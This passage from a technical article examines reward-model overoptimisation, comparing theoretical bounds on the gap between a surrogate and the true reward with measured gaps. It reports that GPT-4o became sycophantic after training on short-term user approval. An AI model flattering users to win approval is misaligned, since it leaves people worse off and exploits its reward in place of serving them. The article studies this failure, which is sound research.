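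The surrogate here included real human judgements, and people also liked the resulting model in the A/B tests. The assumption that most clearly failed is therefore that recorded judgements match what people want. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how users' interactions change over time. A user may enjoy one flattering reply but be worse off after a month of them. A bound on the gap relative to the thumbs ratings would not have revealed this, nor would an audit in which people answered the same question.

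The combined reward may also have been a poor surrogate for short-term approval. The public account gives no reward scores, human scores or KL divergence, so nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this, calculate the gap or check any of the bounds.

### How loose are the bounds?

No published study seems to compare a worst-case bound on the gap with a gap measured by human raters. The closest comparisons use another reward in place of human judgement as the true reward. In the experiments on correlated surrogates, for example, training often improved the true reward even though the correlation assumption alone guaranteed no improvement.

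The best-of-N curves allow a rough comparison of growth rates with the coverage bound, whose limit on the loss grows with √N. Between N = 1,000 and N = 60,000, that limit grows by a factor of 7.7, but β·d², the term subtracted in Gao and colleagues' fitted curve, grows by a factor of only 1.7. The bound covers the worst case, in which all of the surrogate's errors are on the responses that optimisation selects. The real surrogates' errors were less damaging, at least over this range.

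Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, give a bound that is much tighter when optimisation is weak. They combine several surrogates into one score, using a small set of true scores or rankings to learn the combination. Let V be the variance in the human score that the surrogates together can explain, and U the variance they can't. If M is the combination's mean-square error, after a shift that makes the average error zero, then

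gap ≤ (1/λ)·(U + √(V·(M − U))) + terms of order 1/λ²

With the best possible combination of surrogates, M equals U and the leading term is U/λ. When the penalty is strong, the improvement from training directly on human scores is about (U + V)/λ. The gap is therefore at most about U/(U + V) of that improvement, or 20% if the surrogates explain 80% of the variance.

The next table compares this leading term with the true gap in the running example and with the full bound that Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove for any λ.

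| λ | True gap | Leading term | Full bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.043 |
| 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.032 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.044 | 0.079 | 7.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.192 | 0.158 | 15.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.623 | 0.316 | 31.8 |

The leading term is within a factor of three of the true gap when the penalty is strong. By λ = 0.1 it underestimates the gap because it omits the higher-order terms, which become important once C starts to dominate. The full bound always holds, but for λ ≤ 0.2 it is more than ten times the largest possible loss.

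Sargood and colleagues also measured gaps in experiments, using another model's score as the true score. In one test, they steered an image generator towards text prompts using four surrogates and 32 scored images for each prompt. The average score differed from the target by 7.51 points without steering, 2.57 with the best single surrogate and 1.27 with the learned combination. They didn't compare these gaps with values of the bound, and they say the tightness of their guarantees for ranking data has not been assessed.
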